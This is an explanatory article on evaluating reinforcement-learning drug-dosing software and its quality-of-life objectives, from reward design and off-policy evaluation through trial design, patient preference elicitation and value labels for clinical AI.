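SOFA is a standard score for organ failure, and higher scores are worse. The second term is the share of time that the patient's score stays close to its value on admission. As printed, the formula gives the full 2 points to a survivor whose score stays at 10, but little more than 1 to a survivor whose score quickly falls from 10 to 2. The text describes the measure as an increase in SOFA, so the absolute value in the formula may be a misprint. If the code matches the formula, the standard for judging rewards is itself faulty, and calculating it for a recovering patient would have revealed the fault.

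Even with a corrected formula, the screen cannot show whether a quality-of-life term is right, because the ground truth contains only death and organ failure. It could even reject a good term. Suppose a developer adds an accurate term for patients' distress that varies as much as the rest of the reward but is unrelated to survival or organ failure. The sepsis reward's correlation with the ground truth would drop from 0.68 to 0.68/√2, or about 0.48, even though the reward would represent patients better.

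The other results can't fill that gap. Xu and colleagues report how often the software agreed with clinicians, but only for patients who survived, and doctors' decisions are weak evidence of what patients wanted. They also estimate large gains over clinicians, but another language model wrote the scoring formula, which may miss the same things as the rewards it is meant to judge.

A better prompt may not fix a faulty objective. In their 2026 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write rewards for three tasks, including insulin dosing. Even when the prompt described the goal in extreme detail, the reward was often no closer to that goal than one written without any description. Their method uses language models to suggest what to measure, then learns how much weight to give each measure from choices between pairs of imagined courses of treatment. The two courses in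 each pair differ in at most two respects, which should make the choice easier.

They tested this with simulated preferences and with a language model as the judge. For quality of life, the judges would have to be patients. A patient might be asked to choose between two more months of life and two fewer months of numb hands. If the reward ranked such pairs differently than patients did, it would need correcting, however well it predicted survival.

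## Testing a dosing policy, from old records to trials

Once developers are satisfied with a reward, they still have to find out whether the resulting dosing policy helps patients. They can try it on simulated patients, estimate its results from old records, run it silently beside clinicians or test it in a randomised trial. In September 2026, Zhao arranged this evidence into a ladder of six steps:

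| Step | Question | What a quality-of-life objective would need |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Patients' views on the outcomes and weights |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Records that include patients' own reports |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Estimates for quality of life as well as survival |
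| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Checks with other weights and questionnaires |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real care? | Patients' reports from a randomised trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Regular questionnaires while the system is in use |

Zhao's examples of evidence for each step do not include patient-reported outcomes, so the last column adds them. The higher steps depend on the lower ones, so a large trial cannot fix a system whose objective left out the side effect that patients minded most.

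### Simulated patients

In a simulator, developers can compare two policies on the same patient. Wang, Kawano and colleagues released a benchmark for this purpose in *MedGym* in June 2026. They built 770 single-patient models from the records of people with sepsis and kept 70 for testing. The reward was based on SOFA, the organ failure score, with a penalty for using vasopressors. They measured safety separately, as the share of time that blood lactate, which often rises when tissues are short of oxygen, stayed below 4 mmol/L.

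The researchers trained policies for a single patient, for a group of similar patients or for everyone. Some policies changed treatment at fixed times, and others also chose when to change it.

| Policy trained for | Timing | Average SOFA (lower is better) | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | Fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| One patient | Chosen by software | 6.20 | 96.0% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% |
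| Similar patients | Chosen by software | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| Everyone | Fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| Everyone | Chosen by software | 7.45 | 89.4% |

More personalized training was associated with less organ failure. Letting the software choose the timing lowered the average SOFA score in all three cases, but it also reduced the time spent at safe lactate levels in two of them. These safety differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once. They also trained and tested each single-patient policy on the same patient model, an advantage no hospital could provide.

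A second version of the benchmark covers dangerously low blood pressure. Its safety measure is the share of time with an average arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The target range is 65 to 80 mmHg, but the measure has no upper limit. One policy averaged 81 mmHg, and its time above the range counted as safe.

The benchmark's outcomes are all laboratory values, vital signs or scores calculated from them, and none is reported by patients. Even a simulated symptom score would only reflect assumptions about how the dose affects symptoms. Simulation can therefore test whether software pursues a quality-of-life objective competently, but not whether patients would feel better.

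### Estimating results from old records

Importance sampling, one of the basic methods of off-policy evaluation, gives extra weight to the patients in the old records who happened to receive the doses that the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

*G*ᵢ is the total reward for patient *i*. The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose *a* to a patient in state *s*, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would give it. Multiplying the fractions over all the decisions gives the patient's weight, *w*ᵢ.

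Suppose doctors give 80% of patients a low dose and 20% a high dose, and the new policy always gives the high dose. Of ten patients in the records, the eight on the low dose get a weight of 0 and the two on the high dose get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If those two lived for 12 and 18 quality-adjusted months, the estimate is (5 × 12 + 5 × 18)/10 = 15 months. If the second patient had lived for 6 months instead of 18, the estimate would be 9. One person's outcome moves it by six months, and eight of the ten patients have no influence at all. (These figures are invented.)

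Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is 10²/50 = 2. Matches become much rarer when treatment involves several decisions. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time at each of ten decisions, about one patient in 1,024 matches the policy every time and gets a weight of 1,024. In a database of 1,000 patients, there is a 38% chance that nobody matches, which would make the estimate zero.

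Estimating quality of life is harder still, because the matching patients must also have filled in questionnaires. If 1% of 10,000 patients match and a third of those answered, the estimate depends on 33 people.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not require exact matches. It trains a model to predict the value of each dose under the new policy:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state, which tends to pick out doses the model has overrated. FQE uses the estimate for the dose the policy would give, π(*s′*), so it is less prone to that error. The model can learn from patients whose doses matched the policy's for only part of their treatment. But its prediction is a guess if no similar patient ever received the policy's dose.

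Developers can also mislead themselves by training many policies and reporting the one with the best estimate, because some of its lead will be due to luck. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that, without a standard procedure in the field, earlier work often risked overfitting policies and evaluating them inaccurately.

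Such problems may help explain why published results are so suspiciously uniform. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), a systematic review, found that every study reported software that outperformed clinicians. All of them based this claim on off-policy evaluation of old records, and none showed better outcomes for patients.

### When sicker patients get different doses

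Even with plenty of matching patients, old records can mislead, because doctors have reasons for the doses they choose. In this invented example, the high dose raises health utility by 0.05 for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to people with severe illness:

| Patients | Average utility on the low dose | Average utility on the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.80 (80 patients) | 0.85 (20 patients) |
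| Severe illness | 0.40 (20 patients) | 0.45 (80 patients) |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Overall, the high dose looks worse by 0.19. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome. Analysts can correct for it if the records include the severity of the illness, but not if the doctor responded to something nobody wrote down. This is a particular danger for quality of life, because doctors' notes leave out much of patients' fatigue. If doctors lower the dose for patients who look exhausted, low doses will look like a cause of exhaustion in the records.

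The same problem affects studies that compare patients by how closely their care matched the software's advice. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a recent example, an RL system for ventilator settings that also learned from intensive care doctors' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. But nobody assigned patients to receive that care, and doctors may find it easier to use the recommended settings in patients who are already recovering well.

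HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports a similar association between matching care and lower mortality in nearly 11,000 patients. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) comes closer to addressing quality of life because its reward function includes pain relief as well as survival. Its policies were associated with lower mortality, but the researchers list confounding by indication as a limitation and plan prospective studies.

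Timing errors can also distort the records. If a program combines four hours of data into one step, a blood pressure reading from the end of the step may already reflect a drug given at the start. The software then treats an effect of the dose as a reason for choosing it, and testing on records with the same error won't reveal the problem. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes research by Shengpu Tang and colleagues, who found this kind of error in most RL papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own. They estimate that the faulty systems would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states.

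### A false gain in stroke treatment

Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) shows how convincing a false gain can look. Rhee, who works at the company JLK in Seoul, began with a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covered 44,894 people admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The software chose among six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin, first in the acute phase and again at discharge.

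The final reward depended on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, three months after the stroke:

$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3\,[\text{died}] + 0.1\,[\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. With this reward, FQE estimated that the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty when a patient became markedly worse within 72 hours, and the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

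The larger gain also passed a common test for hidden confounding, the E-value. The result was about 18, which suggests that an unrecorded factor would need extremely strong links to both treatment and outcome to explain the gain away.

But the E-value doesn't test the reward. Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and doctors treat severe strokes differently. A model that learns from this reward can therefore mistake the effect of severity for an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding". To check for it, Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's final score from information available before treatment, and then rewarded only the difference:

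$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS} - \text{predicted mRS}}{6}$$

One patient might have a predicted score of 4 and end up at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends up at 2. The original reward is −0.50 for the first and −0.33 for the second, so the patient who did worse than expected gets the higher reward. The corrected rewards are +0.17 and −0.17.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
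|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Original, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Corrected final score | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Corrected final score and corrected penalty | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

Correcting the final score but not the penalty lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, a drop more than twice as large as the one to +0.0025. With disability after one year as the outcome, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

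In theory, subtracting a prediction should not affect the comparison between two policies. If one policy would leave a patient at 3 and another would leave the same patient at 3.5, the first leads by 0.083 whether or not Rhee subtracts the predicted 4 from both. The drop therefore suggests that the evaluation model had failed to separate severity from treatment. Part of the drop could have other causes, since the corrected reward also omits the separate terms for death and good recovery, and the software may learn a different policy from each reward.

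The remaining gain of 0.0025 equals 0.015 points on the Rankin scale, where Rhee treats one point as the smallest change that matters. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.007, so a very small benefit is possible. The correction may have removed some real benefit, perhaps 27% of it, but adding that back would still leave a tiny gain. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left the software little to improve.

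Rhee turned these checks into a six-step list:

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the gain with FQE, and don't rely on the software's own value estimates if they are at least twice as high | They were 5 to 131 times as high |
| 2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the total | 0.21% |
| 3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding | About 18 for the larger gain |
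| 4. Remove the patient's prognosis from the reward | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5. Compare the result with methods that don't use RL | Little or no benefit remained |
| 6. Check whether results for subgroups hold up | A pattern by stroke severity remained, but differences between hospitals disappeared |

With an effective sample size of 0.21%, the 44,894 patients would provide about as much information as 94. Rhee also applied the list to three well-known papers, including the AI Clinician paper, and found that none reported FQE or the last three checks. Their results may still be right, but this explanation has not been ruled out. The list comes from one registry, and Rhee notes that it still needs validation elsewhere.

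The Rankin scale measures disability rather than how patients feel, and the study used no patient-reported outcomes. A quality-of-life reward would need the same check, because patients' wellbeing before treatment probably predicts much of their wellbeing afterwards.

### Running silently beside clinicians

In a silent trial, the software receives live data and calculates doses, but clinicians do not see them. Developers can learn whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often the software's doses differ from the doctors', and whether it ever calculates a dangerous dose. A silent trial does not test whether the software's doses work better, because every patient still gets the doctor's dose.

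A hospital could collect questionnaires during the same period to learn how many patients answer, whether the answers arrive before the next dose, and how well the software predicts wellbeing under the doctors' doses. The hospital could not learn from this how patients would feel on the software's doses.

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent running complicates informed consent in a randomised trial, because the software may have useful information about patients in the silent group that nobody acts on. A hospital should decide beforehand when staff must reveal the software's output, for example if it detects a tenfold dosing error.

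Once clinicians see the recommendations, they may accept, change or ignore them. Zhao describes the result as a joint policy of human and software. If clinicians always reject the lower doses the software recommends for tired patients, the system will do little for quality of life, however good its objective is.

### Trials in people

Most human trials of automated dosing involve insulin. They include the pump trials, the five-day comparison with senior physicians in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, and the small RL trial in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. In cancer, *Personalized dose selection platform for patients with solid tumors* (Blasiak, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial of CURATE.AI, which adjusts chemotherapy using each patient's earlier responses.

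| System | Design and size | Main result | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pumps | 12 randomised trials | About 11 percentage points more time in the glucose range | Not optimised, though some trials measured it |
| Insulin adviser, type 2 diabetes | Randomised, single-blind, 149 hospital patients, five days | Time in range 76.4%, against 73.6% with physicians | Absent from the objective and main result |
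| RL for insulin, type 2 diabetes | No comparison group, 16 hospital patients | Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Absent from the objective and main result |
| CURATE.AI, chemotherapy | No comparison group, open-label, 10 patients | Clinicians accepted 97.2% of recommended doses | An aim of treatment, but not optimised |

Trials of insulin pumps often ask users about sleep, worry or fear of low blood sugar. The pump's algorithm doesn't use the answers, so any improvement in these is a side benefit of better glucose control. Rodrigues and colleagues compare the newer AI systems mainly by glucose and safety results.

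The trial of the insulin adviser tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a new treatment is at worst slightly less effective than the old one. Time in the target range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end would mean about 39 fewer minutes a day in that range, a loss the researchers had decided in advance to accept. In the smaller RL trial, patients did not know how their doses were chosen, and none had severe low blood sugar.

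CURATE.AI best illustrates how the software's objective can differ from the aim of treatment. Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025) states that the treatment was meant to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. But according to the protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, the software used only each patient's doses and tumour markers, which are substances in the blood that can indicate how the cancer is responding.

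The trial mainly tested whether the system was practical, and ten patients were enough for a first answer. NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* adds that some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. They may have felt better as a result, but the trial had no comparison group and no analysis of patients' own reports, so the lower dose is only a proxy for how they felt. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* describes a later pilot of the same developers' platform for high blood pressure and diabetes.

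No randomised trial of an RL dosing policy in intensive care appears to have reported results by early October 2026. The ventilator, sedation and septic shock systems still rely on old records. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) observe in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* that most studies in the field develop models rather than test them prospectively.

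### Designing a trial for a quality-of-life objective

None of these trials tested whether adding quality of life to the objective helps patients. The clearest way to find out would be to randomise patients between two versions of the same software, one that maximises survival alone and one that also counts quality of life. Comparing the new version with ordinary care would mix the effect of the objective with the effect of using software at all. Researchers should stop both versions from learning during the trial, so that the first and last patients in each group are dosed by the same policy.

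The trial needs two co-primary outcomes. Quality of life must be better with the new objective, and survival must not be worse by more than a set margin. Because both must hold, researchers can test each at the usual significance level, but requiring both lowers the chance of success. If each test has a 90% chance of passing and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 81%.

The survival margin largely determines the size of the trial. If the true death rate, *p*, is the same in both groups and the margin is Δ, the number of patients in each group is approximately:

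$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The constants give a 90% chance of passing and at most a 2.5% chance of passing when the new policy really is worse by the full margin. With 20% of patients dying within a year, the formula gives:

| Largest acceptable increase in deaths | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 337 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,345 |
| 2 percentage points | 8,406 |

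A trial needs fewer patients to detect a difference in quality of life if researchers measure it early. To detect a difference of 0.05 in health utility after three months, with the standard deviation of 0.19 from the Dutch kidney cancer registry, they would need 304 answers in each group. If a quarter of patients did not reply, they would have to enrol about 406 per group, and the missing answers could still bias the result. Measuring after a year would take about 1,600 patients in each group, because the 20% who had died would be counted as 0, which adds a lot of variation.

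The margin must be narrow enough that the extra deaths it allows would not outweigh the policy's benefit, even though a wider margin would allow a smaller trial. Suppose the new policy adds 0.05 of utility for one year, and each person who dies early loses two years at a utility of 0.7. For every 100 patients, the gain is at most 5 quality-adjusted years, while five extra deaths would take away 7. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a policy could therefore pass the trial while doing more harm than good. The gain and loss balance at a margin of about 3.6 points, which would require roughly 2,640 patients in each group. Patients should help set the margin because the trial puts their survival at risk.

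An independent committee also needs to review deaths while the trial is running. For example, HealthDay's *Intermittent Hemodialysis Not Noninferior to Continuous Renal-Replacement Therapy* (2026) reports that researchers stopped a kidney trial early after repeated signs of higher mortality in one group. By day 90, 63.1% of those patients had died, compared with 53.5% in the other group. The difference in the main kidney outcome was 6.28 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.22 to 13.79). That interval includes both no difference and a large harm, so the researchers could not conclude that the treatments were equally good.

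Doctors' overrides can make a harmful policy look safe. If doctors replace half of the new policy's doses with the ones they would have chosen themselves, the trial's two groups receive more similar treatment and their death rates move closer together. Researchers should record every override and report how patients did when doctors followed the advice, though these results can be biased because doctors choose when to follow it.

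Blinding matters most for the patients' own reports, because people who know that their software puts comfort first may expect to feel better and say that they do. Patients can agree to a trial of two dosing methods without knowing which one they have, and a pharmacist can prepare capsules that look the same at every dose. Side effects may still reveal a patient's group, so researchers can check the blinding by asking patients at the end to guess which group they were in.

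The trial should also use a different questionnaire from the one used in the reward. If the software learned from the EQ-5D, for instance, researchers could use the QLQ-C30 as the main measure, to check whether the software had improved patients' lives or only their answers to the EQ-5D's five questions.

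## Using the recommendation with a patient

A policy that passes such a trial still has to work for an individual patient in a single appointment. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has to choose among the low, middle and high doses from the earlier example. Her doctor's software predicts survival at each dose and ranks the doses by quality-adjusted months.

### Asking what she wants

The doctor should ask the patient what she hopes treatment will do before anyone mentions a dose, because the software's objective may not account for her answer. If she mainly wants to attend her daughter's wedding in 14 months, she needs to know her chance of being alive and well enough to travel then, and average survival is a poor guide to that. When the objective cannot represent a patient's goal, the doctor can still use the software's predictions but should ignore its ranking of doses.

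If the objective does fit, the next step is to enter her ratings. She could answer most of the questions at home. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a similar proposal for diagnosis, in which patients complete a short survey about their attitudes to risk before a scan. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected any system that left the doctor out, even one that adjusted to the patient's values. For dosing, this suggests the doctor should review the survey answers with the patient before the software uses them.

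In this case, the patient says ten years on the middle dose would be worth six and a half years in full health, which gives a rating of 0.65. Her ratings for the low and high doses are 0.80 and 0.40. The doctor repeats her answers in plain words and asks whether they sound right.

Many patients will skip the questions, so the software needs default ratings. Giving everyone with the same condition the same defaults is safer than guessing them from age, sex or race. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.7 million language model outputs in which recommendations changed systematically with certain labels for race, housing or sexual orientation. It is also safer to mark the ratings on the screen as defaults until the patient confirms or changes them.

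### When an insurer sets the defaults

A lower dose often costs less, so an insurer may want the defaults to favour it. With the average ratings, the middle dose leads the low dose by 0.56 quality-adjusted months. Software that subtracted one month for every $10,000 of drug costs would switch to the low dose once the middle dose cost $5,600 more. The insurer could get the same result without a cost term by lowering the default rating for the middle dose from 0.72 to 0.69, which would look to a doctor like concern for the patient's comfort.

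Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) shows how easily an insurer's view can influence an AI's advice. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy when prompted to assess him as a paediatric endocrinologist would, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing the treatment when prompted to take an insurer's view. The article also mentions a 2023 class action alleging that UnitedHealthcare used a flawed algorithm to deny claims. These examples show that payers have the means and motive to push dosing software towards low doses, but neither involves a dose, so they don't show that any payer has done so.

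Hospitals can guard against this by keeping cost out of the quality-of-life score and showing cost separately. A patient who pays part of the bill may want cost to count, and can say so. The screen should also show who set the defaults. The hospital can check whether similar patients with different insurers receive different doses.

### When the patient cannot answer

A sedated patient or one with advanced dementia cannot rate anything. The doctor can look for earlier written wishes and ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, which may differ from what the relatives would choose themselves. The software can also calculate the dose for the full range of ratings given by other patients with the condition. If the dose is the same across that range, the doctor doesn't need to guess how this patient would have answered. If it varies, the doctor can try one dose, watch for signs of pain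 or distress, and review it on a fixed date.

Basu mentions a proposal for a personalised predictor of patients' preferences. It might help when a patient has no relatives, but it could also reintroduce guesses based on demographics. Its predictions would need checking against the preferences of people who can still speak for themselves. All of these safeguards for patients who cannot answer are precautions, and hospitals would need to study whether they lead to doses the patients would have accepted.

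### Showing the doses

The doctor then shows her the options:

| Dose | Average survival | Half of patients live between | Her rating | Quality-adjusted months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 months | 11 and 27 months | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| Middle | 23 months | 13 and 31 months | 0.65 | 15.0 |
| High | 24 months | 13 and 32 months | 0.40 | 9.6 |

*All figures are invented.*

The third column shows how much patients differ from one another, but not how precisely researchers know the averages. Suppose the middle dose adds three months on average, with a 95% confidence interval from one to five. At her rating of 0.65, the middle dose would have to give 16/0.65, or 24.6 months, to match the low dose. That gain of 4.6 months is inside the interval, so better evidence could change the advice.

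Different answers from her could also change the recommendation. In the earlier calculation, the middle dose overtook the low one at a rating of about 0.70, so if she had said seven years instead of six and a half, the software would have recommended the middle dose. The high dose would need a rating of 0.67 to match the low one, but she gave it 0.40. Rather than give her a single recommendation, the doctor can more usefully and honestly tell her that the high dose is a bad fit for her answers and that the other two are close.

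A screen that displayed only "low dose" would encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the doctors failed to find and correct every error, and 35% to 45% sent faulty drafts without any edits. Checking a dose is a different task, because a doctor can compare the number with a familiar range. But a wrong sentence is easier to spot than a rating of 0.65 that should have been 0.75.

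Clinicians in the CURATE.AI chemotherapy trial accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, which could mean that the advice was good or that they deferred to it. A hospital could test for deference by including some deliberately wrong doses in training sessions with invented patients and counting how many the clinicians catch.

*AI in the hands of imperfect users* argues for designing the software to protect against such biases. A dosing program could ask the doctor to enter an intended dose before it shows its own. It could also list the doses from low to high instead of putting the recommended dose first in green, which critics saw as a problem in Watson's display. Both ideas are easy to test, and a trial should check that doctors don't start entering the intended dose without thinking.

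### Deciding and recording the reason

When two doses are this close, it makes sense to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. The doctor can raise a low dose later, but the tumour may have grown by then. She can also lower a middle dose later, but numbness in the hands may be permanent. The patient chooses the low dose because she works with her hands, and agrees to a scan in eight weeks.

The record should include the software's version and objective, the source and date of the ratings, the options shown on the screen, and the patient's reason for her choice in her own words. If she had picked the high dose, the same record would show that she made an informed choice and that nobody had misread the display.

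It is less clear who is responsible if the choice turns out badly. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, point out that a patient's values may lead a doctor to override the software, and that legal scholars are still working out what this means for liability. Dullabh and colleagues see a particular problem with software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A hospital can at least assign responsibility in writing. The developer could answer for the predictions and the formula, a named committee for the default ratings, and the prescriber for the final dose. This agreement would not bind a court, but it would keep each party from assuming that someone else had checked the weights.

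### Asking again

The doctor should update the patient's ratings by repeating the questions after a scan, a new side effect or a major change at home, and every few months in any case. If the patient rated the middle dose at 0.72 after eight weeks, the advice would change.

Old ratings are especially risky if the patient gave them while her mood was low. Depression could lower her rating of every dose without changing what she thinks of the side effects. With the average ratings of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55, the middle dose is ahead of the low dose. If low mood subtracts 0.25 from each rating, the low dose moves ahead, 11.0 to 10.8. The switch happens at a drop of about 0.19. If her mood lifts after a month but the ratings stay in the system for a year, she spends eleven months on a dose she would no longer choose.

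If side effects are severe, the doctor can reduce the dose immediately, but should repeat the survey at a second visit before making the reduction permanent. The survey should also ask about mood. Someone with depression may still have a settled and reasonable preference for less treatment, so the doctor should respond to a poor mood score by talking with the patient again rather than disregarding their answers. The arithmetic shows that relying on one visit's answers could lead to the wrong dose, but a trial is needed to find out how often this would happen in a clinic and whether a second visit would prevent it.

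### Value judgements inside clinical models

The patient's ratings are the most visible value judgments in the system, but not the only ones. Yu and colleagues find others in the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and that doctors use to reduce the doses of many drugs. Most of the original data came from Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well the equation worked for many other groups. Its developers chose to match a direct measurement of kidney function as closely as possible, and other people chose the cut-offs at which doctors act.

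Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting estimated kidney function (eGFR) according to whether the patient was Black. This made the estimate more accurate but could delay a Black patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, which balanced accuracy against fairness. Dosing software that uses eGFR includes these choices before its developers have written any reward.

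Values can enter a language model at more points. A developer chooses the text for the first stage of training, then pays people to write model answers and rank the model's own. The rankings are used to calculate a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase that reward. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and their preferences affected the answers that a far larger number of users received. The hospital or insurer that writes the prompt can then change the answers further.

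Basu tested whether a patient's stated values can push them back. The experiment gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one cancer case and one heart case. Each case came with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models scored their own recommendations from 1 for the most conservative treatment to 5 for the most aggressive. Basu divided the change in score by 4, the largest possible change:

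$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\left|\text{score with preference} - \text{score without}\right|}{4}$$

Every answer acknowledged the patient's values. Average sensitivity to those values ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. The advice changed in the right direction in 62.5% of the relevant comparisons for Gemini and in all of them for DeepSeek. A sentence acknowledging the patient's values is therefore poor evidence that they affected the advice.

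The experiment doesn't show that the changes were too small, because nobody established how far the advice ought to move. The same treatment for chest pain may be right for patients with quite different values. The experiment also used only two cases, ran each once and had no clinicians check the scores. Attempts to fix the problem gave weak results. Telling GPT-5.2 to start by listing the patient's values slightly lowered its sensitivity. Making it score each treatment on several criteria raised the number of comparisons that changed in the right direction from four out of eight to five.

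A language model could help a patient put preferences into words, while a separate program calculates the dose using a published formula. A hospital can test either one by entering opposite preferences for the same patient and checking whether the dose changes when it should.

### The "Values In the Model" label

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) proposes a broader remedy, a "Values In the Model" label that would accompany a clinical AI tool much as a nutrition label accompanies food. The label would show whether the tool tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs a patient's autonomy against preventing harm, and whether it tries to save resources. Developers would have to disclose any deliberate tuning, such as making the tool recommend more procedures for a hospital that earns a fee for each one.

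Other entries on the label would come from tests with short clinical cases, called vignettes, in which values conflict. In one, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses nutritional supplements, and the doctor must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53% between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers. The plan is to put a large library of such cases to patients, clinicians, insurers and others, then report how often a tool's choice matches that of the majority in each group.

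Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a smaller test of this kind, with 50 cases, 12 language models and 25 American doctors. Each case offers two reasonable options. Doctors label each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards four values: autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers then look for the weights *w* that best explain the choices:

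$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{v} w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here *p* is the chance of choosing the first option, and Δ is the difference between the options on value *v*. Suppose the first option is to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, and Δ is +1 for the patient's good and for avoiding harm, and −1 for autonomy and justice. With invented weights of 0.5 for the patient's good, 0.2 for avoiding harm, 1.0 for autonomy and 0.1 for justice, the weighted sum is −0.4, so the chance of choosing the hold is 40%. Lowering the weight on autonomy to 0.2 raises that chance to 60%.

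Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight in the doctors' combined choices, but only 6.1% to 12.8% in those of GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of individual doctors. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. A hospital that installs one model therefore replaces a range of opinions with one, even if a reasonable doctor might hold it.

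The exact profiles are less reliable than the comparison with doctors. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the order of models by closeness to the doctors stayed much the same, but the full ranking of the four values was unchanged for only two of the 12 models. The doctors were volunteers, mainly from academic centres. OpenAI, which makes one of the four outlying models, partly funded the study. The results apply only to the versions tested, so each update would need a new label, and test cases lose their value once they enter a model's training data.

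These four values don't capture the main question in dosing, which is how to weigh quality of life against length of life. A high dose that prolongs life and a low dose that relieves suffering both serve the patient's good, so two tools with the same profile could recommend opposite doses. Basu's test comes closer because it weighs the two directly against each other. The developer of a dosing program can be more exact still, because the program's objective is already a formula. A useful label for the three-dose software would state that it maximises quality-adjusted months, that its default ratings come from patients with the condition, that it excludes cost, and that its advice switches from the low dose to the middle dose at a rating of about 0.70.

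### The rules in force

No law yet requires such a label. In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software stays outside the rules for medical devices. It must meet all four of these conditions, which Congress set in 2016:

| Condition | What it suggests for dosing software |
|---|---|
| It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | A program that reads a continuous glucose monitor is a device |
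| It displays or analyses medical information | A program that uses records and questionnaires could qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decisions | A program that advises patients directly does not qualify |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | A learned policy that shows only a dose would probably fail |

*The right-hand column applies the conditions to dosing and is an interpretation.*

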